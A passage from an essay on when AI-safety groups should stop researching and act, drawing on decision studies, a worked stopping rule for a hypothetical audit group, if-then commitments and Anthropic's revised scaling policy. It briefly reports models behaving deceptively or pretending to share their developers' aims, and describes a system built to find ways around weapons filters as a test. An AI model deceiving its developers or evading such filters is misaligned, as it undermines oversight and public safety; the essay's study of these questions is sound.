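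Eisenhardt's executives compared options, whereas Klein's fire commanders rarely did. The findings are compatible because a commander has minutes to decide and has seen many similar fires, while an executive has weeks and may never have faced the same choice. The audit group's position is closer to the executive's. It could prepare an endorsement, a pilot audit and a set of amendments at the same time, and follow the bill every week instead of commissioning a report on it. It should also decide in advance who makes the choice if the six disagree. Bezos recommended the phrase "disagree and commit", meaning that people who objected to a decision should support it fully once it has been made.

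Evidence from eight firms in one fast-moving industry can't establish that deciding quickly helps firms elsewhere. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) tested this in 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospitals. Organisations that considered several alternatives at once decided faster in all three industries, but faster decisions were associated with better financial results only where the environment changed quickly, as in biotechnology. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003) followed firms led by 318 chief executives over four years and found that faster decisions predicted higher growth and profit. That still doesn't settle whether speed caused the better results, since a well-run firm may decide quickly because it already has good information and capable managers.

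In *The Speed Trap* (2002), Leslie Perlow and two colleagues described the opposite danger at an internet start-up, where each fast decision increased the pressure to make the next one faster. A safety group that rushes out an endorsement might likewise have to rush its position on every later amendment.

None of these studies measured an outcome similar to reducing the risk from AI. Firms see their profits every quarter, and a firm that makes a bad choice mostly harms itself. Bezos told shareholders that one business success can pay for many failures, because the gains can be enormous while the losses are limited. In AI safety, the worst losses may be as large as the gains, so accepting many failures for the sake of one success can be reckless.

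### One-way doors and commitment in stages

In an earlier letter, published in 2016, Bezos divided decisions into one-way doors, which can't be reversed, and two-way doors, which can. He argued that companies should make the first kind slowly and consult widely, but let a small group with good judgement make the second kind quickly. He thought that large companies tend to treat too many decisions as one-way doors, which makes them slow and keeps them from experimenting.

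In a footnote he conceded that survivorship bias probably affects this observation. Companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large, so the large ones that remain make the opposite mistake of deciding too slowly. His advice to speed up therefore applies to organisations that have survived by being cautious. A new six-person group may instead be rushing decisions it can't reverse.

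Bezos's distinction also suggests that an irreversible decision can be made easier by splitting it into steps, some of them reversible. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Planning* similarly describes a plan as an interim product that people should expect to revise.

The audit group could announce conditional support for the bill now and reserve the right to withdraw before the final vote. Suppose withdrawing loses the group 10 points of reputation but prevents both the good and the harm an endorsement would do. During the session, the group gets the study that is right 75 per cent of the time, and withdraws if the result is unfavourable. As before, backing the bill only after a favourable result is worth 37 points on average. The 45 per cent chance of withdrawing subtracts 4.5 points from that average.

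The plan is therefore worth 32.5 points. An unconditional endorsement is worth 28, and waiting for the study before saying anything is worth 37 if the window stays open. Waiting is better than the plan only if the chance of the window closing during the study is below 12 per cent. That threshold was 24 per cent when the only alternative was to endorse unconditionally. Conditional support is the better way to act early as long as withdrawing loses less than 20 points. If it loses more, the group would rather stick with a doubtful bill than withdraw, so its support is in effect unconditional.

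### Whether the rules transfer to AI strategy

Most of these rules come from settings with at least some of four conditions that favour deciding quickly: fast feedback, reversible decisions, an opponent who gains from delay, and judgement built up by making similar decisions. Some parts of AI strategy meet some of these conditions.

Some AI safety work gets quick feedback. A staff member can find out within a day whether a committee chair likes an amendment, and a researcher can often test a safety technique on a current model within weeks. But it may take years to see whether audits make companies more careful, and there may be no usable feedback on whether audits prevent a catastrophe, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show what prevented it.

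**Reversible moves.** The group can end a pilot audit or withdraw conditional support, but it can't count on getting a bad law repealed.

**Some opponents gain from delay.** Companies that oppose audits can use a slow session to organise against the bill, so during the session the group is in something like a race with them. AI progress shortens the time available, but it isn't an opponent in this sense because it doesn't react to the group's moves. The group also gains nothing by deciding faster than another safety organisation. The military rule can do harm when AI companies apply it to each other, because if each one speeds up to get ahead, none may gain a lead and all have less time for safety work.

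**Experienced judgement.** Nobody has practice at steering the world through the arrival of transformative AI. Confidence gained from years of passing laws, running audits or testing software is not evidence that someone's judgement about that transition is sound.

The table applies these conditions to the rules, beginning with the least demanding.

| Rule | What it needs | Where the audit group can use it |
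|---|---|---|
| Leave two-thirds of the time to others | None of the four, only a deadline and people who still have work to do | The whole project, unless it knows the lead time |
| Commit in stages | Reversible early steps | Pilot audits and conditional support |
| Go with your gut between 40 and 70 per cent | Experienced judgement | Legislative tactics, but not the effect of the law on AI risk |
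| Decide with 70 per cent of the information | Quick feedback and reversible moves | Small steps that it can correct within weeks |
| Act faster than the opponent | Quick feedback and an opponent who gains from delay | Amendments and votes during the session |
| Follow live information and compare several options | Quick feedback and experienced advisers | Following the bill and preparing alternatives |
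| Take the first workable option you recognise | Quick feedback, reversible moves and experienced judgement | Routine dealings with legislators |

One event can call for more than one of these rules. If a company's lobbyist proposes a change to the auditor clause on the last afternoon of the session, an experienced staff member may recognise at once whether it will pass. But she can't tell from experience whether it would ruin the audits, so the group has to decide beforehand which changes it would accept.

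## How deadlines distort judgement

A group that has agreed in advance which changes it would accept may still drop those limits just before the deadline. Psychologists and economists have studied how people decide when time or choices run out, mostly by having students play games for small sums. In some of these games people stop too early, and in others they keep searching long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

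### Exploring less when few choices remain

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, had students choose between two slot machines, each of which paid around a fixed average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, which in half the games meant playing one machine once and the other three times. The student then had either one free choice or six.

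With six choices left, students favoured the machine they knew less about, and picked it half the time even when its average score was 8 points lower on a scale of 1 to 100. With one choice left, they favoured it less. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 valued information more in the longer games and 28 chose more randomly, which is another way to explore.

People adjust in the right direction when their horizon shrinks, but not by the right amount. The students seemed to overvalue information, and the best strategy in this game involves no randomness.

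These students could see on the screen how many choices they had left, but the audit group has to guess. If the legislator calls this session the last chance, members may dismiss a cheap trial, such as a pilot audit, thinking they would have no time to use the result. If nobody has counted the bills still to come, the group may be stopping too early. It could write its estimate of how many bills remain at the top of each agenda. The experiment doesn't show whether this would help, because every student saw how many choices remained.

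### Holding on to the first evidence

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses *need for closure* to mean the desire for any definite answer rather than uncertainty. He thinks time pressure strengthens this desire, so people seize on early evidence and then stop revising. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences* (1983), he and Tallie Freund asked participants to judge a job candidate from favourable and unfavourable information. Participants under time pressure gave more weight to whatever they learned first. The effect shrank when they expected others to evaluate their judgement.

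Philip Tetlock found that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgement. For *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), he gave people the evidence in a murder case in different orders. The order influenced people who didn't have to justify their verdict, and also those who found out only after reading the evidence that they would have to. It didn't influence people who knew beforehand.

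The audit group will probably read the sponsor's own summary of the bill first. If the reasons members give in the last week all come from that summary, the members may have made up their minds too early. The remedy is to tell each member, before the reading starts, that they will have to defend their conclusion to the others. Both experiments tested a version of this, but they date from before psychologists routinely registered their study plans in advance. They also examined judgements people made in one sitting, and pressure that lasts a whole legislative session may work differently.

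### Stopping too early or too late in a search

In *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* (1997), Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport had people play the secretary problem repeatedly, and most stopped too early. Seale and Rapoport suggested that players were also trying to save time, in which case stopping early may have been sensible. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* also reports early stopping in two experiments, using a version of the problem that paid more for a better applicant instead of rewarding only the best.

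Part of this tendency to stop early may come from careless mistakes. A player who continues by mistake can still stop later, but one who stops by mistake cannot resume, so random errors make early stopping common even among people with no preference for it. Suppose a player should pass over the first ten applicants but has a 10 per cent chance of choosing each one by mistake. She has only a 35 per cent chance of getting past all ten.

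The result changes when people have to pay for each look. In *Consumer Search* (2001), Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues asked 97 business students in Hong Kong to search for a flat on a computer. The students visited the flats one at a time, learned only how each compared with those before it, and earned 10 Hong Kong dollars if they rented the best one on the list. They could go back to an earlier flat, but it had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing with each further visit. Some students also paid for every visit. Each student played 100 rounds.

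| Flats on the list | Fee per visit | Best visit at which to start choosing | Average visit at which students tried to go back | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 15th | 12th | 16% |
| 20 | $0.30 | 6th | 10th | 41% |
| 60 | None | 32nd | 25th | 21% |
| 60 | $0.10 | 13th | 21st | More than 100% |

The fee made students stop sooner, but still not nearly soon enough. In the last row, the best strategy would have earned them about $53 over the 100 rounds, but they lost about $20. Practice didn't help, since Zwick and colleagues found no significant difference between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

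The audit group risks losing its window with every week of study, so its position is closer to that of the students who paid. Such a group may be more likely to search too long than to stop too early, despite the usual finding that people stop too early. The comparison is loose because the students paid a small, certain fee, while the group runs a small risk of losing everything.

The students also read meaning into random patterns. They were more likely to accept a new favourite when they hadn't seen one for a while, even though the flats came in random order and the gap was no evidence about the flats that were left. The audit group, however, does learn something from several months without a reversal, because it doesn't know how many arguments remain.

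People can learn to stop at the right time if they get enough practice and can see how good each option is. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) ran an online game in which players opened boxes of imaginary money one by one and won only if they stopped at the largest sum. The 6,537 players played 48,336 games. In their first game, they stopped about a quarter of the time on sums they should have passed over, and passed over at least a quarter of the sums they should have accepted. Within a few games, they came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the best possible success rate of about 60 per cent.

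Earlier studies had found no such learning, but in most of them players had less to learn because they either saw only ranks or already knew how the values were spread. Goldstein and colleagues recruited unpaid players through a blog, a newsletter and a website. Those who stayed for at least seven games showed the same improvement, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from weaker players giving up.

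People can still learn the wrong lesson from a single result. Players who searched too long in their first game and won anyway were less likely to stop in their second, and the effect lasted until about the fifth game. The audit group won't get five tries at the same bill, but it could practise on old ones by reading what was known a month before a vote, deciding whether to endorse, and then looking up what happened. Goldstein and colleagues' players practised on boxes and learned the result at once. From an old bill, the group could learn whether its endorsement would have come in time, but seldom whether the law did any good.

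### Agreements in the last minute

A group also has to agree. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker examined experiments in which pairs had a fixed time to divide a prize and got nothing if they failed. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changing the bargaining conditions affected how pairs divided the prize much more than when they agreed. Lawsuits show a similar pattern. In one sample from 1983, 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 per cent on the day itself.

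Each side in a negotiation has a reason to hold out, because an early concession invites the other side to ask for more. An earlier deadline doesn't remove that reason. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, pairs made similar first proposals and concessions whether they had more time or less, but pairs with less time more often failed to agree, especially when their first proposals were far apart. Among pairs that did agree, those with less time were more likely to do so at the last moment, but this difference disappeared when the comparison included pairs that never agreed.

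The danger for the six members is that nobody changes position for weeks and everyone expects to settle the night before the testimony. If they just move the meeting a month earlier, they may not reach an agreement. It would probably be better for each member to write down a position in the first week, so that they find their biggest disagreements while they still have time to discuss them. The bargaining results make this plausible, but these studies didn't test it.

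### When the most optimistic group acts first

Suppose five groups can each bring about the same harmful action, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising that it is harmful. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The action happens even though nobody is selfish or biased, because one group is enough to carry it out, and the group that does so is the one that most overestimates its value.

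If the deadline leaves less time for checking and the accuracy of each of the five groups falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 83 per cent. These figures apply only if the groups err independently. If all five rely on the same report, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance is only 20 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy.

The curse also works in reverse when any one group can block a useful action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The next table assumes that the groups are equally good at recognising useful actions and harmful ones.

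| Who decides | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can act | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| One group, chosen in advance | 20% | 80% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote does well on both counts, but it takes time to organise, and the groups may not know about each other. Bostrom and colleagues therefore include remedies that don't require the groups to meet. A group can imagine how the others would vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Or it can demand a larger expected benefit before it acts, because its decision makes a difference only if everyone else has held back. In their model, two groups should each act only if the action looks better than neutral by about half a typical error, and with four groups the margin should be a whole typical error.

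The audit group may be in this position without noticing. The legislator needs only one organisation to lend her a member of staff, so she will keep asking if others refuse. Suppose the group initially thinks the bill has a 60 per cent chance of doing good. Its own study, which is right 80 per cent of the time, supports the bill and raises that chance to 86 per cent. If the group then learns that an equally careful group studied the bill and refused, the chance falls back to 60 per cent. After two such refusals it is 27 per cent, well below the 44 per cent needed for an endorsement to be better than staying out.

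If the group finds that it is the only one willing, it should be suspicious. The remedy is to ask the legislator whom else she approached and why they declined, since a refusal from people who were simply busy isn't evidence about the bill's merits. Bostrom and colleagues worked out their remedies mathematically and didn't test them on people. They do cite a real case of restraint from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The moratorium held until a conference the following February settled on guidelines, but one success doesn't show how often such agreements hold.

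The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much caution. It cites the original paper, in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries started much of what we now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some unilateral action corrected the balance. Neither reply shows how deferential AI safety groups are today, and a group that already copies the largest funder's views would make its problem worse by conforming more.

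### Research that never ends

People also put things off when they have no deadline. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir describe offering students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Sixty per cent of those given five days returned it, compared with 42 per cent of those given three weeks and 25 per cent of those given no deadline. But filling in a form is a chore, and a deadline may help people less when they don't know what to conclude.

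Tversky and Shafir also showed that people will pay to wait for information they don't need. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and been offered a cheap holiday, with the offer expiring the next day. Of those told they had passed, 54 per cent would buy it, as would 57 per cent of those told they had failed. But when the result wasn't due for another two days, only 32 per cent would buy, and 61 per cent would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. When Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated the study online with 890 people, the holiday question gave the same pattern but a related question about gambling did not, so the effect isn't universal.

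The audit group would make the same mistake if it asked for another month to wait for a report and nobody could say which finding would change the vote. It could set an end date and go back to the list of planned responses it wrote before the study began. The questionnaire study supports setting an end date, but none of these studies tested the use of such a list.

Waiting also attracts less blame than acting. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, 1990) found that many people would refuse a vaccine that might kill a child, even if the disease it prevented was more likely to kill the child. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the way the questions were asked had exaggerated the effect, so its size is uncertain.

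Accountability, the remedy for fixing on early evidence, can make this problem worse. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1994) asked people whether to allow a drug that would help many patients and harm some. Those who expected to have to justify themselves were more likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. If members of the audit group have to defend an endorsement but never a delay, they will probably delay. Whoever proposes another month of study should therefore have to write down what the month would put at risk. Tetlock and Boettger didn't test this rule, but it seems a sensible extension of their results.

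Comfort is the hardest cause to demonstrate. People who like research are comfortable doing it, and research can't fail in public the way testimony can. These experiments didn't measure how much comfort prolongs strategy work. One sign would be a group's agenda shifting towards questions its members already know how to study, such as AI timelines, and away from phone calls to people who might say no.

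The group could let someone who isn't doing the research decide whether it continues. The nearest evidence is *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), in which Barry Staw and two colleagues followed California banks for nine years and found that those that replaced senior managers were quicker to write off bad loans. That fits the idea that newcomers find it easier to stop what others began, although a bank in trouble may have other reasons to replace managers and write off loans.

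## Writing a stopping rule and revising it

The audit group should write its stopping rule before the session starts, while none of the six has a position to defend. Suppose they have read the bill and think it has a 65 per cent chance of doing good, which they score as +100, and a 35 per cent chance of doing harm, which they score as −60. A two-month study of which is more likely would give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, but they would have a 25 per cent chance of missing the session while waiting for it.

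### The procedure, worked on one bill

1. Name the candidate actions. The group can back the bill now, study it first, ask for changes or stay out. Staying out scores zero. Backing the bill now is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 60 = 44 points.

2. Name the finding that would change the choice. Here it is evidence that companies under similar laws end up with lenient auditors. After such a result, backing the bill would lose about 9 points on average, so the group would stay out. If it backs the bill only after a favourable result, it gets 0.52 × 100 − 0.07 × 60 = 47.8 points.

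3. Estimate the chance of closing during the study. With a 25 per cent chance of missing the session, the 47.8 points shrink to 35.9, well below 44. The study wins only if that chance is below 8 per cent.

4. Fix an end date, and agree what happens if nobody has changed their mind by then. A 25 per cent chance over two months means a closing rate of about 14 per cent a month, so each week of delay loses about 1.5 points. The study would be worth doing if somebody could finish it in two and a half weeks. Nobody can, so the group allows itself one week for the next step. If the six are still divided after that, they back the bill as it stands.

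5. Look for a version that can be undone. The group asks for the three-year expiry clause mentioned earlier, known as a *sunset clause*. The clause lowers the gain to 90, because some companies will wait for the law to lapse, and the harm to 15. Backing this version is worth 53.3 points. Even after an unfavourable study it would still be worth about 18, so no result would change the choice. The study is not worth doing for this decision, however long the session lasts.

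6. Commit in stages. Without the sunset clause, conditional support would be worth 43.7 points if withdrawing after a bad study again loses 10. That is slightly less than simply backing the bill. With the clause, the study gives no reason to withdraw, so the stages should follow the bill's progress. The group can endorse it this week, testify once the committee has settled the auditor clause, and lend its staff member for half the session before deciding about the rest.

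7. Name the triggers that reopen the decision. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a late amendment turns the bill into one worth −30 points. Withdrawing at that point loses 10 points instead of 30, so a trigger that makes the group withdraw saves 4 points on average.

8. Leave a few people investigating, as MIRI did when it moved to policy. The study that can't change this choice may change the next one. If the odds and scores at renewal are the same as for the original bill, the study will be worth 3.8 points, because the date is known and the group won't miss it by studying.

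### How far the numbers can move

All these inputs are guesses, so the group should check how wrong each could be before the answer changes. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Original bill | Study first if | With sunset clause | Study first if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing good | 65% | below 56% | 65% | below 26% |
| Gain if it does good | 100 | below 69 | 90 | below 17 |
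| Loss if it does harm | 60 | above 87 | 15 | above 79 |
| Accuracy of the study | 80% | above 93% | 80% | never |
| Chance of missing the session | 25% | below 8% | 25% | never |

For the original bill, the answer is most easily changed by an error in the estimated chance of doing good. A member who puts that chance at 55 per cent instead of 65 should want the study, and below 13 per cent the group should drop the bill without studying it. Two smaller errors can also change the answer together. If the chance of doing good is 60 per cent and the harm is 75 points, the study comes out ahead by 31.5 to 30, although neither change would be enough alone.

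With the sunset clause, the inputs would have to be very wrong for waiting to be better than acting now. Even a perfect study would be worth 43.9 points after accounting for the risk of missing the session, compared with 53.3 for acting now.

The value of the clause depends on two further guesses. The first is how often legislators would renew a bad law out of habit, which would bring back the full harm. If they did so half the time, the bill with the clause would be worth 45.4 points, and if they did so more than 59 per cent of the time, the original bill would be better. The second is the chance that asking for the clause would make the bill fail. Asking is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 17 per cent.

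### Deciding in advance what will start an action

The triggers in step seven are small examples of *if-then commitments*, which Karnofsky explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator promises to require certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready.

His main example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests a *tripwire* at the point where, with the model's help, somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have more than about a 10 per cent chance of success. A company with such a model could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. The company would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely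 to be able to steal it. A company that couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

Such a commitment lets people argue about the right response before they need it, then act quickly when the evidence arrives. They also don't have to agree on timelines. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can accept the same commitment, since the second person thinks it will require little more than testing for a long time.

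It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Companies therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology. Karnofsky recommended leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when a model seems close to the tripwire. He expected that nobody would ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

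He also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that if AI advanced fast enough the framework might not be ready in time. He suggested an *escape clause* to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. It would release a company from its promise if a rival without similar safeguards was close to building a more capable model.

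*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the world has already failed a test of this kind. In 2020, people might have promised to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done so, or come close, and development has continued. This suggests that people get used to warning signs once they arrive. But nobody made that promise in 2020, and it is easy to look back and invent triggers that events have already met. Anthropic's promise is a better test because the company wrote it down.

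### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

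The policy worked at its first serious test. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help novices make weapons, so it introduced the required safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for making weapons without the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

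He wrote that as an Anthropic employee who had spent a year pushing for a different policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals, with public grades for its progress.

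Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't. Both depend on what is happening inside other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information.

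### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what everyone building advanced AI does. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The thresholds also proved much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

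The same thing happened with the threshold for AI that does AI research. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) decided that its latest model was below the lower of its two research thresholds, but conceded that this judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

Finally, the company had no realistic way to meet the requirements for more capable models. These seemed to include protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet them in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

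Karnofsky adds that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

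### What the critics say

In the first of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. In the second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

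The old promise was less firm than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund blame the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic now sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

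Even so, they came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. That argument depends on their doubt being justified. Even a modest chance that Anthropic would keep its promise could have been valuable, because a leading developer would have had to sacrifice its own interests to pause, which would have made its warning believable. Karnofsky replies that in the current political climate a pause would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

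The pressure he describes can also support the opposite conclusion. If the consequences of crossing a threshold are so serious that a company can't judge honestly whether it has done so, it can remove those consequences, as Anthropic did, or let somebody else judge. The new policy takes only a small step towards outside judgement, requiring an external review only when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out significant information. Karnofsky explains that few organisations are both expert and impartial enough, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage. Those are good reasons to start carefully, but the company still decides whether most of its own triggers have been met.

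### Crossing the threshold in November

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, defined as AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

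The timing fits Karnofsky's account, since the company declared the threshold met once doing so no longer meant a pause. But this is weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. It is unclear whether the old promise would have applied, since no existing model had met the threshold. In an earlier filing, the company admitted that it had not always noticed a sharp acceleration immediately and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

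The Roadmap has at least one success so far. Anthropic aimed to build a system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as well as hundreds of outside testers could. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it did so in October. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results. But the company chose the goal and judged its own result, and finishing three months early may mean the goal was too easy.

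### What makes a trigger hold

A trigger has to be something people can observe. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own deadline. Anyone with the dates can confirm the delay, but people can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. In his second essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This recent promise is even harder to check because outsiders can't observe that belief.

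If nobody can observe the condition directly, the rule can still assign the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic had to introduce its safeguards unless it could show that its model was below the threshold, and it introduced them because it was uncertain. The audit group could similarly require its members to show that an amended auditor clause is still independent.

One named person must also watch for the trigger and call the meeting when it occurs. The staff member who has worked with the legislator all session is a poor choice, because withdrawing would waste her work. If her attachment to the bill made her miss half the bad amendments, the trigger in step seven would save 2 points instead of 4.

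Ignoring the trigger has to hurt a company more than obeying it. Anthropic could afford its safeguards in 2025, but a pause of several years might have ruined it, while breaking the promise mainly damaged its reputation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November the company was public, worth $1 trillion, and losing allies who had helped to build it. Even if the broken promise contributed to that split, the resulting loss is probably smaller than what a long pause would have caused.

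If the audit group puts its conditions in the endorsement letter, ignoring them would embarrass the group publicly, and withdrawing would do less damage because the legislator would have known the conditions from the start.

| Trigger | Who watches for it | Response | What makes it costly to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amendment lets developers choose their auditors | A member who isn't working on the bill | Withdraw support | The endorsement letter names this condition |
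| Two other groups study the bill and refuse to back it | The director, who asks the legislator every two weeks | Decide again within two days | The group must explain itself to its donor in writing |
| Illinois auditors publish their first findings | The member still investigating | Review the group's position on renewal | The group has announced a date for its review |

The second trigger requires two refusals because one would not change the choice. If the other groups are right 80 per cent of the time and work independently, one refusal lowers the chance that the bill does good from 65 to 32 per cent. Backing the version with the sunset clause is better than staying out as long as that chance is above 14 per cent. A second refusal lowers the chance to 10 per cent, below that threshold. Losing the sunset clause is not on the list of triggers because the bill would still be worth 44 points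 without it.

### Changing the rule

The group will sometimes have good reasons to change these triggers. Karnofsky thinks revising a policy should be somewhat hard, but easier than it was for him. He began pushing for the new version a year before it appeared, which is far too long for a group whose bill may fail within three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July in its change log.

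Karnofsky also argued for changing the policy before the company reached the higher thresholds, because a change at the last moment would look like an excuse. The audit group could review its rule on the first Monday of every month and allow no loosening in between. Anyone who wants to weaken a trigger would have to write down what the group has learned since setting it. Similarly, Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal in its Roadmap just because it can't meet it.

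If the committee moves the vote forward by a month, the group should recalculate its end date at once, because the old date was based on a closing rate that no longer applies. The group should keep its trigger unchanged if a company offers to fund its next project in return for accepting a weaker auditor clause, because the offer is not evidence about whether the clause would work.
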